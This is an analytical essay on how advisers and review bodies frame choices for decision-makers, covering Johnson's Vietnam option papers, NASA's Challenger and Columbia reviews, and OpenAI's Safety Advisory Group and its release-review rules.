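1. end the commitment and withdraw as gracefully as possible
2. continue present policies
3. apply gradually increasing pressure without deciding in advance how far to go
4. apply gradually increasing pressure after deciding to carry it through if necessary
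5. apply intense pressure from the start, also to the limit if necessary

The Chiefs believed that only the last two alternatives had a real chance of success. Surprisingly, their first alternative was withdrawal. They firmly opposed it, but they pointed out that it was implicit in the group's papers and that nobody had identified it as a separate option. Their list was more complete than the diplomats', even though they were the officers who most wanted to bomb the North.

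No department backed Ball's argument. He was the second-ranking official at the State Department, but Rusk disagreed with him, and his work was mostly on Europe. In November he wrote another paper, on what to do if the South Vietnamese government was close to collapse. He proposed working through Britain, and through it with the Soviet Union, to arrange a small international conference and a compromise settlement. At the meeting on 24 November he asked whether bombing the North would directly improve the situation in the South. McNamara replied that it would not, unless it reduced the flow of men and supplies.

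People in the administration called Ball "the devil's advocate", although he believed what he was saying. Nemeth's experiments on assigned dissent suggest that the label may have weakened his case. His colleagues could tell the president that someone was working on the case for withdrawal, and treat it as an exercise that Ball would finish when he had time.

There is no sign that Ball's October memorandum reached Johnson in 1964. William Bundy later recalled that Johnson had asked Ball for it at a meeting on 3 October, but according to the State Department, neither the president's diary nor Rusk's appointment book shows a meeting that day. Ball wrote in his memoirs that Johnson first read the memorandum in February 1965, after a White House aide passed it to him. By then Johnson had decided on sustained bombing.

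### From 24 November to 1 December

The principals rejected Option A on 24 November because they thought it would eventually lead to defeat. Of the other two options, Wheeler preferred B, while Rusk, McNamara and both Bundys preferred some form of C. The principals also decided, over Ball's objection, that the loss of South Vietnam would be more serious than the working group had said.

Those at the meeting paid little attention to negotiation, and William Bundy's summary did not deal with it, although he had put it on the agenda after calling early talks "the least satisfactory part of the present script". The drafters then revised Option C again. They had earlier described an international conference at Geneva as the best forum for talks, once several attacks on the North had taken place. In the new version, the United States would firmly resist such a conference and simply "watch and listen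 closely" for signs that its opponents were weakening.

Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador to South Vietnam, joined the principals on 27 November. He described "a losing game" in the South and advised against negotiating until North Vietnam was "hurting". He suggested Option A plus the first stages of Option C. Over the next few days the principals turned this into a two-phase plan. The first phase would slightly intensify existing operations for 30 days, including American air attacks on supply routes in Laos. If the South Vietnamese government improved, the second phase would be a gradually increasing air campaign against the North.

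William Bundy's draft of the plan summarized the alternative that the Joint Chiefs preferred, but someone removed the summary before the paper went to Johnson. The Pentagon Papers infer this and several other changes from markings on a copy of the draft, probably made at the principals' meeting on 30 November. Without this record of the Chiefs' dissent, the paper looked unanimous.

Johnson met his advisers for two and a half hours on 1 December. The handwritten notes track the part of the paper that listed actions for the first 30 days and contain no sign that anyone discussed the overall concept. Johnson approved the first phase. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *President Johnson Agrees to Consider Bombing North Vietnam* describes him as agreeing to the bombing reluctantly and "in principle only". He insisted that pulling the South Vietnamese together came before anything else the United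 States might do.

### How much choice Johnson had

The Pentagon Papers describe several choices that all included more pressure on the North. The final paper, of 1 December, supports that verdict and suggests it is if anything too mild, since the paper recommended only one plan. It omitted October's two courses of negotiation without added pressure, the lesser aims, the original version of Option C and the alternative favoured by the Joint Chiefs.

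The verdict is less convincing as a description of everything Johnson knew. At a meeting on 19 November, he had heard about all three options, and Rusk had mentioned a negotiated settlement. Rusk also planned to send papers on Vietnam to Johnson in Texas. Wheeler attended on 1 December and could present the Joint Chiefs' view without relying on the paper. The Vietnam War Commemoration does not name Ball among those present, though its list may be incomplete. The deletions therefore harmed options without a senior sponsor more than they harmed the military's.

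Johnson also kept some control over the plan. On 24 December the Viet Cong bombed a building in Saigon where American officers lived, killing two of them. Taylor, the Joint Chiefs and the American commander in the Pacific all wanted a reprisal of the kind the first phase allowed, and the administration refused. Johnson could evidently do less than his advisers recommended, but he had no worked-out plan for a different course.

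Johnson may not have wanted a wider choice. According to the Pentagon Papers, the working group was probably getting some guidance from the White House, and McGeorge Bundy was well placed to pass on the president's mood. If so, Johnson helped narrow his own options. The evidence is thin because the volume relies mainly on departmental documents and lacks the White House files that might have shown what he told his staff.

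### Clifford's task force, 1968

Johnson faced another decision about escalation in early 1968. At the end of January, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Wheeler visited Saigon and returned with a request for about 206,000 more troops, although roughly half a million Americans were already in the country. Johnson gave the request to a task force under Clark Clifford, a lawyer and long-standing adviser who was about to replace McNamara as secretary of defense.

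Clifford wrote the following year that his group was supposed to work out how to provide the troops, not whether they were needed. He may have exaggerated, since Johnson had asked for alternatives, but he did concentrate on whether the troops were needed. He asked the Joint Chiefs whether 206,000 men would be enough, how long the war would last and what the plan for winning it was, and their answers did not satisfy him. His group included the secretary of the Treasury, so someone was there to represent concerns about cost, unlike in the meetings that produced NSC-68.

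Civilians in the Pentagon wrote the main drafts under Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary who held McNaughton's old job. Civilians had also done the drafting in 1964, so the important difference was what the drafters now thought of the war. In an early version, they opposed the large increase and proposed using American troops to protect populated areas instead of searching for enemy units. Wheeler objected strongly. The paper Johnson received on 4 March was another compromise. It recommended about 22,000 more troops, a call-up of reserves, a later decision on the rest of the request and a study of strategy.

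Johnson went further than this paper. On 31 March he announced that he was stopping the bombing of most of North Vietnam and was ready for talks. He also said he would send about 13,500 more support troops and would not run for re-election.

Much had changed besides the chair. The Tet Offensive had discredited official claims of progress. The New York Times revealed the troop request on 10 March, and two days later Johnson did badly in the New Hampshire primary. A run on the dollar that month made an expensive escalation harder to finance. In late March a group of respected former officials, most of whom had supported the war the previous autumn, told Johnson that the United States should begin to disengage. By questioning the request, Clifford gave its opponents a senior sponsor, which Ball had lacked in 1964. But it is hard to say how much his questions achieved, because a secretary of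 defense who wanted to send all 206,000 troops would have met most of the same obstacles.

### Gelb and Betts's reply

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents generally understood the odds were poor and were not trapped in the war by their advisers. Gelb knew the opposing case well, having directed the Pentagon Papers and worked for Warnke in 1968. In Gelb and Betts's account, presidents were unwilling to lose South Vietnam or to fight an all-out war, and at each stage they did roughly what they thought necessary to avoid defeat. On this view, option papers favoured the middle course because presidents preferred it.

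The record of November 1964 supports them on the odds. Bundy's group thought that, at best, Option C might lead North Vietnam to pretend to comply and wait for another chance to subvert the South. Taylor's report was also bleak. Johnson's behaviour fits too, because he accepted the most cautious form of pressure his advisers offered and then delayed the second half of it.

Their argument is weaker on the options. Knowing that a policy will probably fail is not much use to a leader who has no developed alternative to compare it with. Johnson knew that withdrawal was possible, but he had not seen a paper explaining how to do it, what terms he might get, or how to limit the damage to American alliances. Bundy had started to address those questions in his lesser aims.

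The best evidence for Gelb and Betts's view comes from July 1965, when Ball argued for withdrawal in front of Johnson. Johnson questioned him at length and then sent large numbers of ground troops anyway. The comparison with November 1964 is imperfect, because by July 1965 the United States had been bombing the North for months and had combat troops in the South, so leaving would have looked more like defeat. Still, a good paper on withdrawal would probably not have persuaded Johnson in 1964.

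Option C might have had a better chance in the form Bundy and McNaughton first conceived, which combined limited force with a real offer to negotiate and an admission that the United States might have to compromise. That was a middle course, and Johnson was looking for one that required little sacrifice. North Vietnam might well have refused to negotiate, as at least one adviser told the working group it would under any of the options. But Johnson never got to decide whether to make the offer, because his advisers had removed it from the plan before he saw it.

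## Launch and flight reviews for Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Both times, engineers had worried beforehand about the part that failed. NASA, the US space agency, had standing reviews with written rules, whereas Truman and Johnson had put together new groups for their decisions. NASA's system makes it easier to see where a warning should have gone and where it stopped.

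### How NASA cleared a shuttle for launch

The launch review had four levels. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Level III consisted of project managers at NASA's centers, including those at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama who were responsible for the booster rockets. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Texas, was Level II. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, was Level I and made the final decision. He chaired the Flight Readiness Review about two weeks before a launch. Starting 48 hours before launch, a Mission Management Team watched for new problems on behalf of Moore and Aldrich.

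Moore therefore depended on what Level III chose to report. Before Challenger's last flight, it reported nothing about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of review paperwork. Yet NASA had classed the seal as Criticality 1 since December 1982, meaning it had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after seal damage on an earlier flight, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to launch. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for six flights in a row. He testified that everyone had known about the O-ring concerns. But Moore and Aldrich had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

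### The evening of 27 January 1986

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA aimed for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. The Mission Management Team met at 2 p.m. and discussed what the cold might do to water drains and the fire suppression system, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. Half an hour later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, met in Utah because they feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the joints in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

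Thiokol first raised its concern about the cold with Marshall in a call at 5:45 p.m. and suggested delaying the Challenger launch until noon or the afternoon. This modest option soon dropped out of the discussion. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, heard a recommendation to delay and proposed warning Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz testified that he made the decision not to take the matter to Level II.

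A second call began at 8:45 p.m. The Commission lists 34 participants, all from Marshall or Thiokol. The engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. That was the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and more hot gas had leaked past the first of a joint's two rings on that flight than on any other.

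The evidence was less clear than it looks now. A flight at 75°F had also had a leak, though a smaller one, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. The 53°F figure marked the limit of experience, not a known failure temperature for the seal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said later that he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified. Nobody recommended a 40°F limit, which Thiokol could have defended more easily and which would also have stopped the launch, since the forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

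Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, then asked for five minutes off the call.

The break lasted half an hour. About ten engineers and four managers were in the room in Utah. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used a sketch of the joint and photographs of soot from earlier flights to argue against launching, and gave up when they could not get anyone to listen. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to recommend a launch, without polling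 the engineers.

The technical argument for launching Challenger was that O-rings had still sealed in tests after technicians cut as much as an eighth of an inch out of them, about three times the worst erosion seen in the joint. But the tests showed how much damage a ring could withstand once it was in place, and the engineers mainly feared that a stiff ring would not get into place quickly enough.

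### The rewritten recommendation

Kilminster read out the new recommendation from handwritten notes and later faxed a signed, one-page version. According to this version, the O-rings would be about 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight and slower to seal, but the temperature data were inconclusive, there was a margin for erosion, and the second ring would seal if the first did not. These points appeared under the words "engineering assessment". The page left out the 53°F limit and the fact that engineers still opposed the launch.

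The argument about the second ring also conflicted with NASA's Criticality 1 label, which meant that nobody was supposed to count on a backup. But most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall wrongly listed the joint as having a backup, and the Rogers Commission thought this might have misled some managers.

Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already given his view and accepted that managers had the right to decide. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at the launch site. He told them that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

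At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument with Thiokol. Mulloy later explained that it was a Level III matter that Level III had resolved, and that the launch broke no written rule. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. Lucas saw the fax, but he was not in the launch decision chain and did not pass the concern on. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the launch center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

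The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The launch director said the same about himself, but hardly anyone would have said otherwise after the accident. A separate dispute that morning, over ice on the pad, gives some reason to doubt the Commission's view. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure him that the ice was safe. Aldrich's own engineers thought the risk was low, and he went ahead. The two cases are not equivalent, because Rockwell's advice was ambiguous while Thiokol's original recommendation was clear, but the ice dispute shows that a contractor's doubts could reach Aldrich without stopping a launch.

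### Which influence mattered most

Who was on the call partly explains what happened. Nobody from Levels I or II took part, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. A safety representative might not have been very independent, because Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. But the engineers who knew most about the seals were on the call and explained their fears at length, so the relevant facts did come up, unlike in the experiments on unshared information.

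The people in charge of the discussions had more effect than the drafting of the fax. Mason cut the number of people deciding from about fourteen to four by calling the launch recommendation a management decision. Reinartz decided how far up the dispute would be reported. The fax had less effect because neither Moore nor Aldrich saw it, but it did reassure Lucas, who said its contents were part of the reason he had not told them about the dispute.

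The reversal of the burden of proof probably did the most to change Thiokol's position. Officially, the default still favored caution, since Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, and Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. But Lund testified that Marshall had always made the company prove it was ready to fly, and that evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail. He could not, and he admitted that he should have noticed the change. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible because earlier flights with damaged seals had survived.

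Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony is the best support for that conclusion, because it made him look bad.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 for a 16-day flight. After about 82 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed it on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact.

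The Mission Management Team, now chaired by Linda Ham, had to decide what to do about the foam strike. The team was supposed to meet every day during a flight, but it met only five times during this one, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Ham was also due to help manage the next launch. If foam was a serious danger, NASA's rules would delay that launch and threaten a deadline of 19 February 2004 for adding a part to the International Space Station. NASA headquarters had given employees a screensaver counting down to that date.

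When the team first discussed the strike, on 21 January, Ham said that not much could be done about damage, so it was not really a factor during the flight. She wanted to know whether NASA had had good reasons to keep flying after earlier foam losses. Later that morning she wrote to her boss that the reasoning "was lousy then and still is". She was willing to criticize a weak argument, but she was thinking about the next launch. Like the directive leaders in Flowers's experiment, she had also stated her view before the analysts finished their work. She may have been wrong that little could be done. In a later study for the accident board, NASA judged that rescuing the crew with the shuttle Atlantis would have been feasible but very risky if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

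By then engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing with its satellites or telescopes. On 17 January the head of the group that had found the strike on film asked Wayne Hale, a NASA manager, for the pictures. On 21 January a contractor's manager made the same request to Lambert Austin, another NASA manager, on behalf of employees in the Debris Assessment Team, which was estimating the damage. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed his own superiors the same day, warning that without better pictures the estimates might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

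Austin called the military on 21 January to ask how to get pictures of Columbia, and the next morning Hale asked it to start planning for them. Austin then told Ham, who asked four officials whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. All four said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which took the cancellation as a final refusal.

In Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), Ham says that she never received a formal request for pictures. This may well be true, because Rocha had gone through the engineering department instead of the managers running the flight. But SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference with Linda Hamm* shows that she said at the same press conference that Austin had called her about a possible request on the morning of 22 January. She said she had asked who wanted it,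 so she knew that somebody did. As in 1986, the people with doubts had to make the case, but the engineers needed the pictures to get the evidence managers wanted that pictures were necessary.

The managers also knew little about the military pictures they were refusing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no sign that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph.

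### The damage model and the slide

Without photographs, the engineers had to rely on calculation. They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deep a piece of debris will cut into the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the cut. The debris has length *L*, diameter *d* and density *ρ*, and *V* is its speed perpendicular to the tile's surface. *V₀* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *τ* are the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape, with the other variables fixed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

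Engineers had checked the Crater formula for diameters of up to 2 inches, but for Columbia they used 6 inches. The foam's speed and density were within the range they had checked, but its volume was not. The test pieces had measured at most 3 cubic inches, and the board's best estimate for the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as much. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

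Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small pieces, and because the formula left out a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but neither showed that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger.

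The team spent less effort on the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon rather than tile. It used a similar formula there, based on tests with ice, which predicted a hole if debris struck at more than 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that it would not break through, because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no further analysis. The foam had hit the front edge and critically damaged it.

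On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight, and he summarized them for Ham's team. According to the title of one slide, test data indicated "conservatism" for tile penetration, which a manager would read as good news. The warning that the flight was far outside the test data appeared only in the last lines, below several levels of bullet points. The team's upper estimate for the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The statistician Edward Tufte later made this slide a well-known example of bad technical writing.

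The drafters put their reassuring conclusion first, as most people do. They apparently did not mean to hide the uncertainty, since they belonged to the team that had asked for photographs. A manager could have uncovered the problem by asking what "conservatism" meant, but the transcripts described by Spaceflight Now contain few questions. Ham's team unanimously accepted that the worst likely outcome was local tile damage that NASA might have to repair before the next flight.

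### Vaughan's explanation

The usual account of Challenger is that the managers who knew about the danger failed to tell their superiors. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the Rogers Commission's conclusion similarly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

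Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had slowly come to accept the seal damage together. Each time a flight returned with a damaged O-ring, they analyzed it, found a reason why it was tolerable, and recorded that reason through the proper procedures. The next flight then started from a slightly lower standard. She called this the normalization of deviance. It needs no cover-up and hardly any rule-breaking, because people can drift into danger by following the rules. The two accounts lead to different predictions:

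| Question | If the cause was poor communication | If the cause was accepted deviations |
|---|---|---|
| What had senior officials heard about earlier seal damage? | Little or nothing | That it happened and was acceptable |
| Did managers follow the rules? | They broke important ones | They mostly followed them |
| What if Aldrich had heard the dispute? | He would have stopped the launch | He might have accepted Marshall's answer |
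| What happens once NASA improves its reporting? | The problem goes away | Another part goes the same way |

The evidence supports Vaughan's answer to the first question. According to the Rogers Commission, Moore had heard about O-ring erosion in the summer of 1985 and accepted Marshall's remedy, which was to raise the pressure in the leak test. Nobody told him that this test was probably making the erosion worse by blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Aldrich testified that the readiness reviews had once described the erosion in some detail, but later mentioned it only as another instance that was not of concern. Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich never learned of it through the anomaly reporting system.

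The evidence is mixed on whether Marshall followed the rules. In 1983 NASA dropped the requirement that Level III report most safety problems to Level II, so not reporting them was often within the rules. But the rules still required Marshall to report launch constraints, and it had not done so. Marshall also departed from normal practice by making Thiokol prove that the launch was unsafe, as Lund and Boisjoly both noticed. Vaughan's account helps explain why a 53°F minimum sounded so unreasonable to Marshall that evening, but it explains less well why nobody mentioned the two-hour argument to Aldrich when they had him on the telephone.

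Columbia is the strongest evidence for Vaughan's explanation, because the same pattern recurred with a different part. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's flight, a booster was hit by foam from the same area of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. For the first time, the program did not class such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, and at the next readiness review managers accepted that it was safe to keep flying. Calling the strike on Columbia dangerous would have required many of the same people to contradict that decision. The accident board largely adopted Vaughan's explanation, but this is not independent confirmation, because she worked for the board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents.

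If Vaughan is right, a better summary on the night before Challenger's launch would have helped less than the Commission believed. Moore and Aldrich would have read about the engineers' fears after years of reports that seal damage was acceptable. They would at least have known that the boosters' manufacturer had at first advised against launching, which was new.

### Separate technical authority and STS-121

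The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. During Columbia's flight, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, Bryan O'Connor, heard about a possible request for photographs and said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

The board recommended moving control of technical requirements, including the power to waive them, from the managers responsible for cost and schedule to an independent engineering authority. Safety staff would have their own budget and report to headquarters. NASA adopted a version of this, called technical authority. Engineers and safety officers now have their own chain of command, and a program manager cannot waive a technical requirement without their agreement. Either side can take a dispute up to NASA's administrator. This addresses the problem of 1986, when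 Reinartz could decide alone not to take the matter higher.

The first serious test came in June 2006, at the readiness review for Discovery's flight STS-121. On the previous shuttle flight, a large piece of foam had again come off the tank. Engineers had since removed one source of it but had not redesigned the small foam ramps that kept ice from forming on brackets along the tank. O'Connor, still the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, both declared the flight "no-go" until NASA fixed the ramps. They wrote their dissent on the readiness documents. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their reasons in person and decided to launch.

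Griffin argued that he was risking the vehicle and the program more than the astronauts, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. He also worried that a delay would put more pressure on the schedule before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese did not contest his decision to launch, largely because they too thought the crew would have a refuge. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

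A safe return does not show that Griffin was right, just as earlier flights with damaged seals did not show that the seals were safe. But the review worked much better than those of 1986 and 2003. Griffin knew that delay was an option, who favored it and why, and he took public responsibility for rejecting it. O'Connor's behavior suggests that the reform, or the shock of Columbia, had changed how a safety chief saw his job.

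STS-121 was a fairly easy test, however, because the dissenters were two of the most senior people at headquarters and the administrator was in the room. It does not show that a warning from someone like Boisjoly, an engineer at a contractor, or Rocha, who was several levels below Ham, would have reached Griffin. The chief engineer and the head of safety also worked for the administrator, so they were independent of program managers but not of him.

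### Starliner

A more recent investigation suggests that separate authority did not fix every problem with NASA's culture. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on a test flight meant to last 8 to 14 days. Its propulsion system developed faults on the way. After reviewing the data and running ground tests, NASA brought the capsule back without them that September. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025.

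NASA chartered an independent team to study the technical, organizational and cultural causes of the Starliner incident, and released the team's report in February 2026. The agency put the flight in the same mishap category as Challenger and Columbia, although nobody was hurt. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the team blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) adds that the investigators found communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct.

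These findings are serious, but they do not show that anyone suppressed dissent. A communication breakdown could mean that a warning never reached the people in charge, as in 1986, or that they heard it and misunderstood. Unprofessional conduct could mean that managers silenced critics or that people argued openly but badly. On the most dangerous choice, whether to bring the astronauts home in Starliner, the decision-makers were given the cautious option and chose it, even though Boeing had said publicly that it was confident the capsule could return the crew.

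## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and three release decisions

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives its internal reviewers less power than NASA does. A NASA program manager can no longer waive a technical requirement without the agreement of engineers who report to someone else. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) examines the most capable models before release and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions.

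In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, after giving the model's hacking abilities its highest risk rating. Later that month it called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Much less is public about what reviewers told OpenAI's leaders before these three decisions than about what advisers told Johnson or Truman, but the rules the reviewers worked under are public and quite detailed.

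### From test results to a decision

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023 through the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That document also set up a Preparedness team to work on catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI still used its risk levels to classify Astra in September 2026.

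The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help.

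Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads it and decides whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for a deeper study. If the model has reached a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, evidence of how well they work, and the risk that remains. The SAG then sends leadership its recommendation and reasons.

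OpenAI does not specify who writes the two reports, which is a significant gap because the SAG learns about most of the tests from these reports. The Safeguards Report should include any notable limitations of its evidence. This would have helped Columbia's managers, but someone still has to decide which limitations are notable and where on the page to put them. The SAG can ask an outside expert for a second opinion but does not have to.

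Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster".

One person can therefore choose the members, choose the chair, skip the group's advice and make the decision, so the SAG is about as self-commissioned as a review body can be. Terms are short, so a leader who tires of a sceptical member can wait for the term to end instead of dismissing them. The rules also have some advantages. OpenAI expects the chair's job to rotate, which makes it harder for one person to dominate the group for years, as Burns did at the Federal Reserve. And because the leader can decide without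 the group's advice, the group does not have an unintended veto that would let it stop a launch by failing to meet.

The rule against filibustering is broader than that purpose requires. It lets leadership go ahead without the SAG's advice even when the SAG is ready to give it, and the framework does not specifically require leadership to tell the board when this happens.

OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports, the SAG's decision and the group's reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. An engineer at Thiokol in 1986 could have used such a right to discover that the fax had left out his objection. But the record covers the group's decision as a whole, and the framework doesn't provide for recording dissent. When members disagree and the chair settles the matter, leadership may never learn that anyone objected.

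### The SAG's three findings

Once the SAG has read the Safeguards Report, it can do one of three things:

1. find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and recommend deployment
2. ask for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work
3. find that the safeguards are not sufficient, and recommend other conditions of deployment, or more or better safeguards, that would be

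None of these findings is a recommendation against deploying the model. A member who thinks that no available safeguard would be enough has to express that opinion under the third finding, which covers what would make the release acceptable. The SAG could presumably go beyond the question it is given, as most of the hydrogen bomb scientists did, but its rules do not encourage that.

The refusal appears elsewhere in the framework. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, then, if the SAG asks for more evidence and nobody does anything, the model stays unreleased. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, where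 Thiokol's engineers thought it belonged before Marshall's questions reversed it.

How firm the fallback is depends on who decides what "sufficiently" means. The SAG assesses this, but leadership can reject its recommendations and accept residual risk. If the SAG finds a High model's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive disagrees, the text can be read in two ways. Either the ban on deployment still applies and leadership can only choose different safeguards, or the chief executive's acceptance of the risk settles the question. The text gives leadership all final decisions, which slightly favours the second reading.

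OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the exception, but the SAG has to consider the risk from other companies' models in all its judgements about safeguards, so a drafter who favours release can credibly argue that holding back would achieve little.

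When the SAG wants more done, it will strive to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm." This is partly common sense, since a review body that always demands the maximum will soon be ignored, and a less disruptive measure is better if it works equally well.

The SAG seldom knows exactly which measures will work. Suppose it thinks that stronger monitoring has an 80% chance of being adequate, and that three more months of testing with a small group of users would raise this to 95%. If it regards 80% as good enough, under the pledge it would recommend monitoring. The chief executive might have been willing to wait three months for the extra certainty, but would not learn that the choice existed. The British Treasury's guidance avoids this problem because it calls for a more ambitious version alongside the preferred option.

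The pledge therefore favours release, whatever the evidence about a particular model. This could skew the SAG's advice, but it does not show that it has. The SAG only has to "strive", must still address the risk of severe harm, and could describe several options while recommending the mildest. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what the SAG does in practice, because the company does not publish its recommendations.

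### Who sits on the two bodies

The board set up the SSC in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee decisions that he or his subordinates had made. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised the committee without him. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board, became its chair.

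Under the 2025 framework, the SSC can see how decisions are made, review them, and demand reports from leadership, while the board holds the power to reverse them. The SSC is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee can require measures up to and including halting a model's release.

Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain campaigns for stricter nonprofit control of OpenAI and has little reason to flatter the company, yet it cites this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. Kolter was also under oath, which makes his testimony better evidence than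 a press release. The testimony does not show what the SAG had recommended in those two cases, so the SSC may have been correcting advice that was too lenient or supporting reviewers who wanted more time.

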